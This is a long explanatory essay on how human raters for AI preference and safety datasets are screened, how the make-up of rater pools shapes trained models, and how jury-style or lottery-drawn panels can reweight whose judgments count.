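The project also assigned all controversial or harmful prompts to specially trained staff at one of the institutions, partly to protect the outside raters from distress. The dataset contains about 10,000 such examples. The rule was humane, but it left outside raters with no say on the subjects where their opinions were most likely to differ from the staff's.

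Screening questions with known answers work best when they also teach workers the rules. In early trials for *Cicero* (2018), a crowdsourcing study in which workers argued with each other about the right answer, the researchers filtered workers by their scores on known-answer questions, but many who passed still didn't understand the rules. The researchers replaced the filter with a quiz that explained each rule and gave feedback after each answer, and they dismissed anyone who still failed after the allowed retries.

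### Agreement as a test

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, lists two standard criteria for screening raters: agreement with other raters on the same example, and agreement with experts. The debate experiment used the first. Its researchers did not want to use the correct answers to select judges, so they removed the quarter of judges who agreed least with the others, along with anyone whose explanations they rated as low quality. The agreement cutoff removes a quarter of the group even if everyone in it is good.

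OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT by checking how far they agreed with its own researchers. Applicants flagged sensitive content, ranked model answers and wrote their own replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and scored the replies out of seven. They used flexible cut-offs of 75% agreement and a score of six. They also wanted a team that could recognise what different groups find offensive, but could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked applicants for which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive content. They made their selection from anonymised data.

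Reaching 75% agreement with the researchers is harder on some questions than on others. With two options, someone who guesses will agree with them half the time, so a person who shares their view on half the items and guesses on the rest will reach about 75%. On difficult questions, even the researchers may not agree with each other more often than that. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, its researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

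Anthropic's researchers used lighter screening in the same year. They expected that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well, so they spot-checked the workers' writing. They banned a few workers for very poor work but did not filter anyone on agreement. They hoped a larger, more varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. They later found that their raters agreed with them only about 63% of the time, so an average rater would have fallen below OpenAI's cut-off, although the two companies' tasks were different. One drawback of the lighter screening was that raters often preferred answers containing broken web links.

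In Coyne's terms, OpenAI's raters had the extension role and Anthropic's raters had the evidence role. Removing people who disagree with the staff suits the extension role, but Coyne calls it "self-defeat" when the raters are meant to reflect community standards.

### Raters who use AI

Raters who pass every test can still have a chatbot do the work. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, nine of whom admitted using AI to fill in the survey. Of the 100 respondents who had used crowdworkers to collect written answers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The true number affected is probably higher, since researchers with more than five years' experience noticed it more often (60%). But people worried about the problem may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

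Most of the 44 inferred from clues that workers had used AI. Twenty-eight mentioned a writing style typical of AI and 28 mentioned suspiciously fast work, while only nine had workers who told them they had used it. Five used detection software, which is unreliable. Even so, 17 rejected workers' submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld pay, while 13 took no action.

A false accusation can keep a worker from getting later jobs, while a juror whom a lawyer wrongly suspects of bias just goes home or joins another trial. On Mechanical Turk, a person with 1,000 submitted tasks falls below a 99% approval rate after 11 rejections, and then loses access to jobs that require that rate, such as the one that led to 29 hires from 1,000 applicants.

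The survey covered written answers, but chatbot use may be harder to detect in ratings, because a click on answer A or B has no writing style. If a rater copies a chatbot's choices, the developer pays for human feedback but gets AI feedback. Agreement filters may not help, and could even favour raters who copy a chatbot if its choices are close to the majority's.

### Who removes a rater, and who can object

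Each step of screening has at best a loose equivalent in court.

| Step in screening raters | Who removes people | Reason | Nearest equivalent for jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry requirements | The client or platform | Too little approved work | The qualification form, with grounds set by law |
| Known-answer questions | The client or data company | Too many wrong answers | None, because courts don't test jurors on sample cases |
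| Agreement with researchers or other raters | The client or data company | Different judgments | Removing opponents of the death penalty |
| Suspected use of AI | The client | Writing style or speed | A challenge for cause, which a judge must accept |

The agreement test, which selects raters whose judgments match the company's, is the screening method least like voir dire. A judge may remove a prospective juror who has already decided the case, but not one who would weigh the evidence differently from the judge. A court using an agreement test would show prospective jurors ten old trials and keep those who voted as the judge would have.

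When a prosecutor strikes a juror, the defence may want to keep that juror and can challenge the strike under *Batson* if it appears to be based on race. When a data company removes a rater, the users who would have benefited from the rater's judgments can't object, because they don't know the rater exists. The company usually sets the screening test, marks it and acts on the result. It also has no fixed limit on how many raters it can remove, whereas a lawyer has a set number of peremptory strikes.

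### Separating carelessness from disagreement

A developer has good reason to remove a rater who clicks at random, runs two accounts under different names or works for a competitor. These reasons are similar to the grounds for removing a juror for cause. They don't cover a rater who reads carefully and reaches an unpopular conclusion, but a developer can't distinguish that rater from a careless one using a single agreement score.

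Suppose 1,000 careful people apply, and 200 of them hold a minority view on religion and politics. The test has 50 questions, and the pass mark is 38, or just over 75%. Thirty questions, such as whether a reply contains an arithmetic mistake, have answers that careful people accept whatever their politics. Everyone gets these right 90% of the time. The other 20, such as whether a joke about a religion is harmful, are contested. On those, people with the majority view agree with the researchers 80% of the time, and people with the minority view 40%. The table compares this test with one that uses only the 30 uncontested questions and a pass mark of 23.

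| Applicant | Chance of passing with all 50 questions | Chance of passing with the 30 uncontested questions |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, majority view | 98% | 99% |
| Careful, minority view | 18% | 99% |
| Guessing at random | Less than 0.1% | 0.3% |

The full test reduces the minority's share of the careful raters from 20% to about 4%. The shorter test, which leaves out the contested questions, keeps that share at 20% and still stops nearly everyone who guesses, so the contested questions do almost nothing to catch careless people.

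Real screening may have a smaller effect than in this invented case. OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test. These raters agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters, so the test did not obviously make the team more like-minded. But OpenAI hired the second group to find out whether other people would like the model's answers, not to measure the effect of screening, and we can't tell from overall agreement whether the test removed a particular minority.

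The *BeaverTails* project shows how disagreement about values can become a quality problem. Its researchers and raters disagreed about how a model should handle topics such as marijuana legalisation and gun control. The researchers attributed this to their own criteria being too simple, and discussed difficult cases with the data company almost every day. They accepted a batch only if agreement reached 90%. Over two months, the agreement rate rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Clearer instructions would explain the rise, but so would raters learning which answers the researchers wanted, and the two can't be told apart from the agreement rate alone.

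### A voir dire for raters

A developer could borrow the better parts of voir dire without bringing in lawyers. The rules might be:

1. **Publish the grounds for removal before recruiting.** They would include careless work, fraud, undisclosed use of AI and conflicts of interest. Disagreement would count only in tasks where raters are applying the company's own policy, and the company would tell them so.
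2. **Test for carelessness with uncontested questions.** A question would qualify only if reviewers with different backgrounds and politics all gave the same answer.
3. **Record the reason and the evidence for every removal.** The rater would see both and could reply before losing the work or the pay.
4. **Give someone the job of objecting.** This person would argue for keeping the rater, as the opposing lawyer does in court, and somebody outside the project would decide.
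5. **Compare removal rates between groups,** and publish the results.

Publishing the grounds for removal would help some raters cheat, but the company could keep the test questions secret. A larger difficulty is that the fifth rule requires personal data. OpenAI's anonymous survey reached only about half its team, and nobody could have linked the answers to removals. An outside auditor could store raters' background details under code numbers, so that the people removing raters never saw them. Kirk and colleagues recommend attaching a coded rater identity to every judgment.

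Suppose the auditor examines a pool of 1,000 raters, 200 of whom belong to a religious minority. Over a year, the company removes 100 of the raters.

| Recorded reason | Minority raters removed (of 200) | Other raters removed (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed uncontested questions | 6 (3%) | 24 (3%) |
| Fraud or conflict of interest | 2 (1%) | 8 (1%) |
| Suspected use of AI | 8 (4%) | 16 (2%) |
| Low agreement with other raters | 20 (10%) | 16 (2%) |
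| All reasons | 36 (18%) | 64 (8%) |

The pool alone would hardly reveal a problem. The minority's share falls from 20% to 18.2%, a comparative disparity of only 9%. But minority raters were more than twice as likely to be removed. As with a jury pool, the auditor can divide the gap by its standard deviation, which for two groups is

√(p(1 − p)(1/200 + 1/800)),

where p is the removal rate for everyone together. For all reasons combined, p is 10% and the standard deviation is 2.4 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is about 4.2 standard deviations. Chance would very rarely produce that.

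Judging by the recorded reasons, minority raters were no more careless or dishonest than the others. The gap for suspected AI use is about 1.7 standard deviations and could well be chance, but the auditor might still check whether the company mistakes second-language writing for a chatbot's. The gap for low agreement is 5.4 standard deviations, so the auditor would reread a sample of those raters' judgments without knowing who made them. If the work was careful, the company should reinstate the raters and stop using low agreement as a ground for removal.

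The auditor should count judgments as well as people. If 20 raters supply 80% of the data, removing one of them could matter more than removing dozens of occasional raters.

Comparing removal rates is much less useful in a small team. Suppose a company has 40 raters, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and removes two of the eight minority members and three of the other 32. The removal rates are 25% and 9%, but if the company had removed five raters at random, at least two would have come from the minority about 26% of the time. Because the gap could be due to chance, the auditor would have to read the files of the five removed raters.

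## How much the make-up of a rater pool changes what a model learns

Suppose a screening test reduces a minority's share of a rater pool from 20% to 4%. The trained model will change only if the minority judges some answers differently from other raters and training carries that difference into the model. Whether groups rate differently is easier to study, because it takes only ratings and some facts about the raters. To find out whether the difference affects the model, researchers have to train models on different pools and compare them.

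### Whether groups rate differently

Comparing two groups' average ratings can mislead. If the older raters in a dataset happened to judge nastier conversations than the younger raters did, the older group would give more "unsafe" ratings even if both groups had the same standards. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, addressed this with a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of items, raters and groups at the same time.

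A search of conference papers produced 1,062 candidates, but only eight were safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographic traits and their country. One of the eight is PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. The smallest dataset has 119 raters and the largest about 4,300.

The analysis starts from a simple equation:

rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + remainder.

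A rater's strictness is how far their ratings tend to fall above or below the average across all the items they judge. Between-rater variance measures how much strictness differs from rater to rater. Saakyan and colleagues added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to the equation, and calculated how much of this variance those traits accounted for. They did the same with cultural zones, which group countries by history and by their people's answers to the World Values Survey. The zones don't always follow geography; the Philippines, for example, is in the Latin American zone.

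| Dataset | What raters judged | Variance explained by demographics | Variance explained by cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Safety of AI-generated images | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 4.4%* | 18.4% |
| PRISM | Safety of chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 10.5%* | 1.7%* |
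| D3 | Offensive language | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CREHate | Toxic language | 5.6% | 0.4%* |
| Severity | Seriousness of harmful topics | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Average | | 5.2% | 5.1% |

*Not statistically significant.

Culture explains some variance that demographics do not. Adding cultural zone to an equation that already included demographics explained another 4.6% of the variance on average and significantly improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets. NLPositionality was a poor test of culture because 97% of its raters came from a single zone.

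The average for culture depends heavily on the CulturalFrames dataset. Without it, the average would be about 3%. Raters from each culture in CulturalFrames judged a different set of images, so some of the 18.4% may come from differences between the images.

### Small averages and large disagreements

Someone's demographic group or cultural zone therefore explains about 5% of the variation in strictness. But strictness is an average over many items, so two groups can be about equally strict overall and still disagree sharply about a few items.

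Suppose two equally large groups judge 100 items and agree on 90 of them. On each of the other ten, 20% of one group and 80% of the other say "unsafe". Over all 100 items, the groups' average rates of saying "unsafe" differ by only six percentage points. If individual raters' rates have a standard deviation of about 13 points, group membership explains just 5% of the variance in those rates. Yet the majority judgment on each of the ten disputed items would depend on which group a developer recruited from.

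Saakyan and colleagues found real items like these. One comment expressed disgust at the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from countries with secular values considered it harmful, but all five from countries with more traditional values did. A post congratulating Uganda on fighting homosexuality was called harmful by 11 of 15 raters in one group of countries and one of five in another.

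To count such items, they divided countries into four quadrants by whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they put more weight on survival or self-expression. An item is **culturally sensitive** if the probability that a majority of exactly one quadrant would consider it unsafe is over 50%. If k of a quadrant's n raters said "unsafe", they modelled the share of the whole quadrant who would say so with a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. For the comment about the Church, all five raters in one quadrant said "unsafe", which gives a 98% probability that most people in that quadrant would object. None of the eight raters in the other quadrant did, which gives 0.2%. The probability that only the first quadrant would object is 0.98 × (1 − 0.002), or about 98%, so the comment counts as culturally sensitive.

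By this definition, 10.9% to 13.9% of items were culturally sensitive in the four datasets with enough items and raters to give a useful figure. A pool that left out the objecting quadrant would probably rate these items as safe. In the Severity dataset, only two of 66 items qualified.

The figure of about 10% is generous. On rating scales, any answer above "completely safe" usually counted as unsafe. A quadrant also needed only three raters, and groups that small can disagree by chance. If 30% of people in each of two quadrants consider an item unsafe, and three raters from each judge it, the method will flag it about 17% of the time even though the quadrants hold identical views. Most of the datasets average 26 or more raters per item, which makes chance disagreements rarer, but when the researchers raised the threshold from 50% to 70%, only about 3% of items remained. They describe the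 results as a rough estimate.

Recruiting the missing quadrant might not change an item's label either. If five people from each quadrant judge an item and only one quadrant objects, the other 15 raters outvote it. Coyne distinguishes a diverse pool, which includes a wide range of people, from a representative one, whose proportions match the population. A diverse pool is enough to reveal that somebody objects, but the developer must still decide how much an objection from one part of the world should count. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that objects could lead to censorship and needless refusals.

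### Individuals and groups

Most of the variation in strictness is between people in the same group. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could predict individual ratings from age, gender, race and education. The dataset had 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, covering offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations.

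When the model had been trained on other ratings by the same people, the four traits helped a little, but a code number for each rater helped much more. When it had to predict ratings by new people, the traits added almost nothing. This seems to be because a rare combination of traits works like a name. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, the model can learn her rating habits from that description without learning anything about Hispanic women. The traits improved predictions mainly for people with unique combinations, and hardly at all for people who shared theirs with many others.

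A person's values predict their ratings better than their demographics do. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. These profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the original ratings. Demographics gave small and mostly insignificant gains, except on a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation strongly predicted people's answers. When raters judged the safety of chatbot conversations, sorting them into two groups by their values kept 60% of the useful information.

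This resembles the findings on jurors, whose attitudes to the death penalty predict their votes better than their age or occupation does. The comparison with demographics makes the value profiles look somewhat more useful than they are, because the profiles come from the same people's ratings, whereas a developer knows demographics before anyone has rated anything. An organiser cannot easily set a recruitment quota for a rating habit that only shows after a hundred ratings.

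In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 user requests from 0 to 100. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed traits to act in combination. People who had experienced more online abuse or used social media more often gave higher ratings. Race, income and the importance of religion did not predict ratings by themselves, although race affected how much weight people gave to harm to children.

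These studies show that a rater pool matched to the population's age, sex and race may not match its opinions. This weakens the case for relying on demographic quotas alone, but it doesn't mean that recruitment is unimportant. It also doesn't weaken the case for a lottery, which balances values and rating habits as well if most of the people drawn take part.

### Accuracy and calibration

Whether an unbalanced pool harms a model depends partly on what the developer measures. **Accuracy** is how often the model gets the yes-or-no answer right. **Calibration** is how closely the model's probabilities match the share of people who give that answer. Suppose 70% of people find a post offensive, and one model gives a probability of 70% while another gives 55%. With a cut-off of 50%, both models label the post offensive, so they are equally accurate on it, but the second model's probability is 15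 percentage points too low.

The difference matters if a website removes only posts above 65%, or sends those between 40% and 60% to a human moderator. It also matters in RLHF, where the reward model learns both which answer people prefer and how strongly they prefer it. If an unbalanced pool lowers the share of raters who prefer answer A from 70% to 60%, the reward model still scores A higher, but A's lead falls by about half, and training pushes the model towards A less strongly.

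### A simulation with unbalanced pools

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested this with 3,000 tweets. Real people had already said whether each tweet was offensive and whether it was hate speech, and the researchers used 12 judgments of each. From these they simulated a population divided equally into two types. If a share p of the real raters called a tweet offensive, a type A person did so with probability p − β and a type B person with probability p + β, with limits at 0 and 1. The researchers varied β from 0.05 to 0.30 and built four training datasets for each value:

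- a representative one, with six judgments from each type for every tweet
- an unbalanced one with six from type A and three from type B
- a more unbalanced one with nine from type A and three from type B
- an adjusted one, which started with six and three and then corrected the imbalance.

The correction, called PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication), borrows a standard method from opinion polling. Each group's weight is

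w = P / S,

where P is the group's share of the population and S is its share of the pool. Type A makes up half the population and two-thirds of the pool with six and three judgments, so its weight is 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75. Type B makes up half the population and one-third of the pool, so its weight is 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5. Only the ratio matters, and multiplying both by 4/3 turns them into 1 and 2. The developer therefore keeps each type A judgment once and includes each type B judgment twice, which gives six of each without hiring anyone.

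The table shows how the pools would judge four invented tweets on average when β is 0.2. The adjusted pool has the same averages as the representative one.

| Real raters who said yes | Representative pool | Six A, three B | Nine A, three B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 63% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 48% | 45% |
| 30% | 30% | 23% | 20% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 8.3% | 6.3% |

Both unbalanced pools underestimate how many people would find the first three tweets offensive, but the majority answer changes only for the tweet at 55%.

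Eckman and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, on 2,000 of the tweets and tested it on 500 others. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's probability and the share of raters who had said yes. For offensive language, the unbalanced pools produced worse calibration, and the gap widened as β increased. The adjusted pool did about as well as the representative one. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of offensive tweets the model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The score hardly differed among the four pools, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the effect of the pool's make-up.

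The results for hate speech were much less clear. Calibration was unstable, the correction did not improve it, and the representative pool did worst for values of β between 0.10 and 0.20. The researchers attributed this to the rarity of hate speech, which accounted for only 16.7% of judgments, and to the design of the simulation. The design may have had this effect because probabilities cannot fall below zero, as the last row of the table shows. If 5% of real raters called a tweet hate speech, type A's probability drops only to zero instead of falling by the full 20 points, while type B's rises to 25%. The representative pool's average is then 12.5%, and the unbalanced pools come closer to the original 5% by accident.

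This problem disappeared when the researchers looked only at tweets where 40% to 60% of raters had said yes. On these tweets, the representative and adjusted pools led to better calibration than the unbalanced ones for both offensive language and hate speech, and there were signs of better accuracy for hate speech.

Reweighting has limits that don't show up in a simulation with two known types. A real developer doesn't know which traits separate type A from type B, and weighting by a trait unrelated to the ratings corrects nothing. Copying judgments also adds no information, so the 12 judgments in the adjusted pool are equivalent to only about eight independent ones, by a standard formula from survey statistics. If a group is absent, S is zero and there is nothing to copy, so the developer has to recruit people from that group.

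### Training on real groups' judgments

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether differences in how real groups rate answers persist in models trained on those ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts related to gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then trained seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups.

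Models trained on different groups' ratings differed, but only slightly. Those trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about 5 points, and so did training on White instead of Black participants' ratings. Each effect was limited to the quality being rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not change emotional awareness. The results don't show whose feedback was better, because GPT-4o-mini scored all the models, and its scores for emotional awareness may match some groups' judgments more closely than others'.

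These comparisons are more extreme than most recruitment decisions, since each model learned from only one group. If the effect is proportional to each group's share of the pool, raising the share of women from 50% to 60% would reduce toxicity by about a third of a percentage point.

The way the researchers combined conflicting ratings made a bigger difference. Compared with an untrained model, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, averaging the ratings by 23, and taking a majority vote by 16. Using only answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 4, which may partly reflect a lack of data, since raters agreed completely on only about 15% of answers. But the amount of data wouldn't explain why averaging worked much better than majority voting, since both leave one label per answer. A developer who recruits a balanced pool and then takes majority votes could lose much of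 what the minority contributed.

Having more raters in the pool doesn't guarantee that a group will influence the model. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, found that the group models matched least was the largest in the pool, with 169 raters. Models from different organisations showed nearly the same mismatch, which suggests that it began before anyone fine-tuned them for the task.

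### Which items depend on who rates them

The make-up of the pool has the clearest effect on items that divide people. Li and colleagues found the most disagreement about requests of medium to fairly high harmfulness, such as a question about which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm. A small change in who answers can reverse the majority on such a request, but not on the requests the researchers used to mark the two ends of their scale, one about the weather and the other about how to traffic children.

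Even when raters disagree, the make-up of the pool affects what a model learns only if the people missing from it hold different views from those in it. If men and women are equally divided over a joke, a pool of men will produce the same result as a mixed one. Views are more likely to differ between groups defined by religion, sexuality or politics. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) found that demographics were weak predictors of ratings of chatbot safety, but stronger predictors of ratings of toxic or offensive language, politeness and doctors' communication with patients. Orlikowski and colleagues had found that demographics did little to help predict ratings in the same offensiveness and politeness data. The studies are hard to compare directly because over 90% of the raters in Xu's tests on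 those two tasks had also appeared in the training data, so the model could learn their personal habits too.

When raters disagree, the developer sometimes needs better instructions more than different raters. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examined 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. It derived simple rules that reproduced each person's ratings and compared them with rules derived from experts' ratings. Some raters had marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Recruiting a more representative group would not fix that misunderstanding. Others thought it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject instead of correcting a user, an issue the instructions did not clearly settle. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat,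 and the chatbot responded kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Clearer instructions would make the ratings more consistent, but someone would first have to decide which group was right.

For questions of fact, a rater's knowledge matters more than which group they belong to. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of two people who are each asked twice whether a lack of vitamin D can increase the risk of fractures. The one with medical knowledge says yes both times, and the other says no both times. Their disagreement is as stable as a difference in values, but one of them is wrong. Raters chosen by lottery would make this mistake about as often as the public does.

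## Training models on panels chosen to represent the public

A developer that already has ratings from thousands of people can change whose judgments count without recruiting anyone. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) did this by simulating a jury. Their program predicts how each rater in a dataset would judge a new item, and the person using it chooses the mix of raters whose predicted judgments decide the result. Later projects have drawn panels from existing raters by lottery or asked members of the public to help write a model's rules.

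### Choosing the mix of a simulated jury

Gordon and colleagues used ratings of 107,620 social media comments by 17,280 people. Five raters had scored the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 4, and every rater had answered questions about traits such as gender, race and politics. Most had judged only about 20 comments, so the program has to predict how they would score nearly all the others. It works much like a streaming service that uses someone's past ratings, and those of similar people, to predict whether they will enjoy a film. But nobody has rated a new comment, so the program also has to learn from the comments' wording.

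To classify a comment, it goes through four steps:

1. The user describes who should fill each of 12 seats, for example six conservatives and six liberals.
2. The program picks raters at random who fit those descriptions.
3. It predicts the score each of them would give and averages the 12 scores.
4. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the 100 averages. A result of 1 or more counts as toxic.

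The program also reports how many of the 100 juries would have decided the other way, which shows the user how much the decision depended on which jurors were drawn.

A small change in a jury's makeup can reverse a decision. Suppose the women in the dataset would rate a comment 1.5 for toxicity on average and the men 0.8. A jury of three women and nine men averages 0.98, so the comment stays up. With four women and eight men, the average is 1.03, and the comment counts as toxic. The program can search for the smallest change that would reverse a given decision.

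Most of the improvement in prediction came from adding each rater's identity. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, missed individual ratings by an average of 0.90 points. Adding the raters' demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their identities reduced it to 0.61. This fits the finding of Orlikowski and colleagues that demographics are little help in predicting how a particular person rates. The standard classifier was also much less accurate for some groups than for others. Its average error was 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters, while the jury program's was 0.62 for Asian raters and 0.65 for Black raters.

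Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. The original raters were 74% White. The moderators' juries contained 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied. On average, these juries reversed the standard classifier's decision on about 14% of comments, mostly divisive ones. Two raters picked at random disagreed 46% of the time about the comments whose classification changed, and 37% of the time about the rest.

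The 14% probably overstates the effect of the mix of raters. It comes from a comparison with the standard classifier, and the jury program predicted ratings better than that classifier even when the mix stayed the same. For comments that ten people had rated, the program's average error in predicting their mean score was 0.27, against 0.41 for the classifier. Some decisions may therefore have changed because the program was more accurate. To isolate the effect of the mix, the researchers would have had to compare the moderators' juries with simulated juries that kept the dataset's original proportions.

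Chance only picks the individuals for each seat in this method. The user decides what the seats are, so a website owner could leave out any group they found inconvenient. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that organisations publish the mix so that people affected can object to it, as a lawyer can object to a strike under *Batson*. They also point out that their jurors never deliberate. The jurors don't know they are serving and can't correct a wrong prediction of their views.

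*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to language models, using data from PRISM and simulated raters. Its preliminary results suggest that the jury's makeup and the voting rule can substantially change the outcome, particularly when jurors' preferences differ widely.

### Drawing a panel from PRISM

Sana and colleagues replaced the user's choice of seats with the kind of lottery used for citizens' assemblies. They drew their panel from PRISM, whose 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and live in 38. The participants completed a survey about themselves, and 1,396 of them then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. About a third of the conversations were about a controversial subject, another third were about values, and the rest were about whatever the participants liked. Few rating datasets record so much about their raters, and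 researchers need those details to apply quotas afterwards.

The researchers turned the conversations into 57,750 pairs of answers from 1,394 raters, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. They used LEXIMIN, which maximizes the lowest chance of selection among raters, to design a lottery over panels of 145. Every panel had to resemble the US adult population on seven traits, including religion. The panel they drew met all the quotas, and no group with a firm quota was more than 4.4 percentage points from its target.

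They trained Llama models, which Meta offers for download, by direct preference optimization. For each pair, this method calculates a loss, a number that is high when the model favours the answer the rater rejected. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. If rater i judged Nᵢ pairs, the rater's own average is

Lᵢ = (sum of the losses on rater i's pairs) / Nᵢ.

Averaging within each rater first gives someone who judged 100 pairs no more influence than someone who judged ten. This removes a problem in early datasets, where a few people supplied most of the judgments.

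The **Hard Panel** trains only on the people the lottery selected. For a panel S with k members, its loss is

hard loss = (1/k) × (sum of Lᵢ over the members of S).

The **Soft Panel** keeps everyone and weights each rater by their inclusion probability πᵢ:

soft loss = (sum of πᵢLᵢ over all raters) / (sum of πᵢ over all raters).

In the earlier example of 100 volunteers for a panel of ten, LEXIMIN gave each young non-graduate a 100% chance of selection and each older graduate a 4% chance. In a Soft Panel, one young non-graduate would therefore count as much as 25 older graduates, and the pool's two young non-graduates would together have a fifth of the total weight. When there is a quota on only one trait, the weights are in the same ratio as those of PAIR, the correction borrowed from opinion polling.

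A short proof connects the two panels. Rater i contributes Lᵢ/k to the hard loss if the lottery selects them, and nothing if it doesn't. Since selection has probability πᵢ, the rater's average contribution over many draws is πᵢLᵢ/k. Adding up all the raters gives

average hard loss = (1/k) × (sum of πᵢLᵢ over all raters).

Every panel has exactly k members, so the inclusion probabilities πᵢ add up to k. In the pool of 100, they add up to 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10. Replacing k with the sum of the πᵢ turns the average hard loss into the soft loss.

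For any given model, the Soft Panel's loss is therefore the average loss over all the panels the lottery could have drawn. Training on a single panel can still produce a different model than training on the average would, because that panel may be unusual.

### The Hard Panel's lead

Sana and colleagues compared five versions of a Llama model with eight billion parameters. One had no preference training, one was trained on all the PRISM pairs without weighting them, and two used the Hard Panel and the Soft Panel. The fifth was trained on the preferences of 230 raters whom PRISM's makers had marked as a representative US sample.

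The test used a constitution of 75 clauses that about 1,000 Americans had helped write in an earlier project. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each clause, or 3,000 in all. Each version answered every question, and GPT-5.2 ranked the five answers to each from best to worst. It repeated each ranking five times, with the answers in a new random order each time. In the table, an answer scores four points for first place and none for last.

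| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Times training used each pair | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| Representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons with the full pool's answers, GPT-5.2 preferred the Hard Panel's answers 61.8% of the time and the Soft Panel's 52.0% of the time. The ranking was the same for models with one billion and three billion parameters. The Soft Panel's lead over the full pool grew with model size, from 0.04 to 0.08 points, but the Hard Panel's lead was 0.49 points for the smallest model, 0.56 for the middle one and 0.53 for the largest.

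### Whether representativeness explains it

The Hard Panel gained almost 12 percentage points over an even match, while the Soft Panel gained only two. If the models improved because their raters matched the US population, the two panels should have done about equally well, since both follow the same lottery. The Soft Panel also draws on far more people, which should make it less sensitive to any one person's quirks. In the pool of 100 volunteers, its weighted ratings would carry about as much information as ratings from 35 equally weighted people, compared with ten in a Hard Panel.

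The Soft Panel's small gain may not come from the quotas either. The full-pool model was trained on unweighted pairs, so people who judged more pairs had more influence on it. The Soft Panel both gave raters equal influence and corrected their demographic mix, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

Sana and colleagues suggest two reasons why the Hard Panel did better than the US sample. LEXIMIN avoids giving people with rare combinations of traits a negligible chance of selection, which may bring in viewpoints that an ordinary sample misses. It also gives people with identical traits the same chance, which could reduce the effect of unusual individuals. Neither reason explains why the Hard Panel did better than the Soft Panel, whose weights come from the same LEXIMIN probabilities. Both reasons also rely on properties of the lottery as a whole, and the researchers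 drew only one panel from it.

The training method might have held the Soft Panel back, which could account for part of the gap. Training processes the pairs in small batches, and the researchers rescaled the weights within each batch. A rater with a very large weight then dominates one batch but can't outweigh the other batches, so the correction is weaker than the formula implies.

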